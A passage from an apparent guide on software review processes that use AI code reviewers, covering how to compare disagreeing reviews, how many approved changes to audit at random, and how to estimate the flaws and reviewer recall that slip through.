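If a code-only review reports a missing ownership check and a review that includes the author's description doesn't, a person should find out why. The team should compare the reviews' diagnoses rather than their verdicts, because two reviews can block a change for different reasons. Verdicts also varied more than diagnoses when Chen and colleagues reran PRGuard, so comparing verdicts would waste more of people's time.

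Disagreement between reviews can help only with flaws that at least one review reported. In the formula, it mostly protects *a*, by making sure that somebody looks at a finding before the team drops it. AI reviewers miss many of the same flaws, so two reviews that report no flaws are a poor reason to exempt a sensitive change from human reading.

### Auditing approved changes at random

Every other rule leaves some changes that nobody reads, and the team can't learn what is in them by looking elsewhere. A random audit takes a sample of the changes that have passed the whole process and has people examine them thoroughly. If a share f of those changes is flawed, the number the team must draw for a chance p of including at least one flawed change is:

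```
n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − f)
```

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for a different kind of audit, in which developers at AI companies have to explain their own work to an independent auditor without help from AI. The first three rows below are theirs. The last applies the same formula to a team with 10 flawed changes in every 1,000 and an AI reviewer that catches three quarters of them, which leaves about one flaw in every 400 approved changes:

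| Share of changes that are flawed | 50% chance of drawing one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 920 | 1,840 |

A small audit can show that developers don't understand a quarter of their own work, but it will usually miss a rare vulnerability. Even when the sample includes a flaw, the auditors have to notice it. If they notice only half of such flaws, the numbers in the last row roughly double.

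An audit is more useful for estimating how many flaws still get through:

```
flaws still passing ≈ (flaws found / changes audited) × changes approved
                      / share of such flaws that auditors find
```

Suppose the shop approves 10,000 changes in a year, and its auditors catch half of the flaws in the changes they audit. If they audit 400 changes and find two flaws, the estimate for all 10,000 is 100 flaws, but with only two found, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 360. If the audit had found none, there could still be as many as 150.

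The same figures give a recall for the shop's real changes, which no benchmark can provide. If its review process caught 150 real flaws that year and 100 got through, the recall was 60%, with a range from 29% to 93%. That range is too wide to show which of two good reviewers is better, but it narrows as the audits accumulate. The auditors' detection rate matters just as much, and the team can measure it by adding known flaws that the review process missed to the changes being audited. If the team assumes too high a rate, it will underestimate how many flaws are getting through.

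Auditors can sample more heavily from sensitive code if they weight the results to account for it. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 changes touch customer data, and the auditors read 200 of those and 200 of the rest. If they find two flaws in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 10 flaws before correcting for those the auditors missed. Treating the 400 as a single random sample would give 50. Changes that an auditor chose because they looked suspicious can't go into this estimate, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

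The auditors could also borrow from Bodkin and colleagues' proposal and ask the developer to explain, without AI, who may download an invoice and which line of code enforces that. Nobody has yet tried these audits in practice, and they were designed for AI research, but the question directly concerns a rule that may not be written down anywhere.

Auditors can also use each flaw they find to check the routing rules. If the missing ownership check turns up in a one-file change by a trusted developer, a rule based on file count or the developer's history would not have sent the change to a person, but a rule covering new routes to customer records would have.
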